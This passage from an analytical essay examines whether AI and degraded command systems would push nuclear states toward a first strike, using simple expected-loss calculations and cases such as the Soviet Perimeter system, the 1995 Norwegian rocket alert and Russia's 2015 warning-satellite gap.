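Edward Geist later gave reasons to doubt that AI would expose hidden forces. In his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, he argues that more sensors and computers cannot be relied on to remove the confusion of war. Lin (2025) explains the argument in a review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Some of the data will be wrong, by accident or because an enemy planted it, and no one can tell from the data alone which parts to ignore. The calculations can also grow faster than the available computing power. If each of twenty objects might be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a million possible combinations, and with forty objects there are about a trillion.

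Lin notes that this result applies to the worst cases. Ordinary cases may be manageable, and a computer can often find a good approximate answer quickly. But an approximate answer may be useless for a disarming strike, because a few missed launchers could destroy several cities.

The defender would also adapt. It knows its own forces better than the attacker does, and can use simulated attacks to test decoys and other countermeasures. Geist expects AI to be especially useful for this. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes his idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems of deception that would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and misleading radar returns. Some AI researchers at the 2017 workshops had similarly expected states to fool tracking programs with altered inputs.

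This reply is strong for mobile missiles and submarines but weaker for command systems. A government cannot move a bunker or easily hide a large radar, and Press expects accurate conventional weapons to threaten even hardened fixed sites. Deception could also dangerously confuse a rival. If a false signal protects one launcher by suggesting that ten are moving, the rival might think an attack is being prepared.

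### How fear can loosen control

Leaders who doubt they could retaliate have options short of striking first, most obviously launch on warning. Suppose that, in the model, a real attack leads to a loss of 120 if they launch on warning and 160 if they absorb it first. Leaving false alarms aside, striking first would then look better only if an attack seemed more than 67 percent likely (80/120), instead of 50 percent. Launch on warning therefore removes some of the pressure to strike first.

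Launching on warning risks responding to a false alarm and starting a war, with a loss of 80. If the leader thinks the chance of an attack is 10 percent, launching on warning beats waiting only if the chance of a mistaken launch is below about 6 percent. On a calm day, when the chance of an attack seems to be 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 1 in 2,000. A policy of launching on warning that looks sensible during a crisis may therefore be reckless if it continues afterwards.

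Another option is to give officers authority in advance to launch if the leaders are dead or out of contact. Suppose a leader has an even chance of surviving an attack long enough to give an order. If ten officers in different places could also give it, each with the same chance of surviving, at least one would survive in 99.9 percent of cases. But if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching without good reason during the crisis, the combined risk would be about 1 percent.

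Press explains that moving weapons out of their bases tends to require this kind of delegation because, if only the top leaders can order a launch, an enemy can disable the dispersed force by killing them. Strong states have delegated too. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave others authority to launch in various circumstances.

A government could also automate retaliation, which would remove the risk of a rogue officer but add the risk of a faulty sensor or program. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that governments confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. He adds that there is not yet enough evidence to test this, since AI has barely entered nuclear systems.

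### Perimeter, without the legend

The Soviet Union came closest to automated retaliation with a system called Perimeter, late in the Cold War. The journalist David Hoffman, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, describes three conditions for using it. Higher authorities had to give permission in advance, sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on the ground, and all communications had to fail. Duty officers in a deep bunker could then launch special rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the ordinary missiles in their silos.

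The legend is that a computer could do all this alone. Soviet engineers did design such a version. In 1993 Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile institute, told an American interviewer that he and his staff had devised an automatic trigger. It would have used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or cut off. Two senior officials approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of a general, and it "was never realized". This account appears in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, as a summary based on the interviewer's notes. Hoffman agrees that the Soviet Union considered and rejected a fully automatic system, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*

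Part of the confusion comes from the name "Dead Hand", which some writers use for the rejected trigger and others for Perimeter as a whole. A RAND study of accidental nuclear war describes Dead Hand as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. In Hoffman's account, human officers could also act without such commands, but they could refuse to launch. Researchers still disagree about exactly how Perimeter worked and whether it ever became fully operational.

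Perimeter's present condition is even less certain. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who helped to run Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said in 2018 that the system had been improved, but what he meant is unclear. Geist and Lohn cite unconfirmed Russian media reports that it uses some kind of AI.

Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less hasty. Hoffman told ABC News that a leader could hold back on a doubtful warning that might have come from a flock of geese, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. In the model, a reliable system like this lowers C2 and makes waiting safer. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, so it could reassure Soviet leaders without deterring American ones.

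### Why a first strike remains unattractive

An attacker would have to destroy or paralyse nearly all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once. Suppose it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.6 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance per launcher, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 percent.

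Submarines make a first strike less likely to succeed because they are hard to track. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that underwater drones have limited power and difficulty communicating, and that watching even the narrow passages used by British and Chinese submarines would take a huge number of sensors. Better AI would not solve these problems without better batteries and electronics. An attacker could instead try to stop launch orders from reaching the submarines, so the number of separate communication routes matters.

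An illustration shows how much one outage might change. It assumes that an attack has a 60 percent chance of cutting each route for launch orders, independently of the others, and uses the same costs as before, with C1 at 80:

| Routes for launch orders | Chance that an attack cuts them all | C2 | Threshold for striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 8% | 109 | 73% |
| Five, with one offline for replacement | 13% | 116 | 69% |
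| Two | 36% | 143 | 56% |
| Two, with one offline for replacement | 60% | 172 | 47% |

Taking one route offline lowers the threshold for striking first by about four percentage points for the state with five routes and nine for the state with two. This supports Press's view that weaker states are more exposed. It also suggests that adding a temporary route before switching off an old one would be a cheap precaution. Even in the worst case, the leader would strike only if an attack seemed about as likely as not. The figures would be less reassuring if the routes shared a satellite or a software fault.

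Leaders may also be more reluctant than any such calculation implies. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (National Security Archive, 2009) describes a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders were told that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of their industry. A general recalled that when officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to press a button, he "trembled" and asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

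### Did past gaps produce the predicted behaviour?

The Soviet Union provides the best evidence that leaders may plan to strike first if they fear their command system would not survive an attack. Surikov said that the Soviet Union planned mainly to strike pre-emptively, because well-informed leaders doubted that their communications, launch systems and missiles could respond effectively after an attack. He said they saw launching during an American attack as a much less attractive fallback. This is one person's account, given after the Soviet collapse, but Surikov had worked on missiles and related systems for more than 30 years.

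Yet the Soviet Union did not strike first, even when its fear of attack was unusually high. From 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was to avoid missing enemy preparations for a nuclear attack, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, quoted in History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. Fear of such an attack contributed to the scare over the 1983 Able Archer exercise.

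Russia's warning and command systems were in poor condition after the Soviet collapse. In January 1995, Russian radar operators reported a Norwegian research rocket as an unidentified missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* recounts that officers thought for a few minutes that an American submarine had fired it, and that the alert activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Yeltsin did not launch. Relations with the United States were fairly good, which presumably made a surprise attack hard to believe.

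Russia had a gap in its satellite warning in 2015, while American warning satellites remained in service. There is no public sign that Russia prepared a first strike or that the United States tried to exploit the gap. This does not test the theory of pre-emption, because the gap did not coincide with a severe crisis. If Russian leaders put the chance of an American attack at 1 percent, the model predicts no strike whether their threshold was 80 percent or 50 percent. The gap is better evidence against preventive war, since the United States had a temporary advantage and did not use it. Any change in who could launch Russian weapons would have been secret.

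Milder reactions are easier to find. Geist and Lohn think Russia's doubts about the safety of its mobile missiles helped to revive its interest in large silo-based ones such as Sarmat, which may depend on launch on warning. In an interview translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Yesin warned that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have to replace its policy of retaliation with one of pre-emption. He was retired and may have been trying to discourage the deployment. Neither case involved a half-finished command upgrade.

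Vulnerability can also last for years without leading to war. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), Podvig treated Russia's vulnerability to a first strike as a continuing problem. He argued that cutting high-alert forces to about 500 warheads on each side would hardly reduce that vulnerability, and so would not reduce the risk of a launch after a false alarm.

The absence of a first strike in the early 1980s, the mid-1990s and 2015 is weak reassurance, as is the record of no accidental nuclear explosions. Even if the risk had been 10 percent each time, there would have been a 73 percent chance of no first strike in any of the three periods. Researchers could learn more from smaller changes, such as orders that raised alert levels or delegated launch authority while part of a command system was out of service. Records of these orders may survive in archives, and there are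 probably enough of them to compare such periods with those when the same systems were working.
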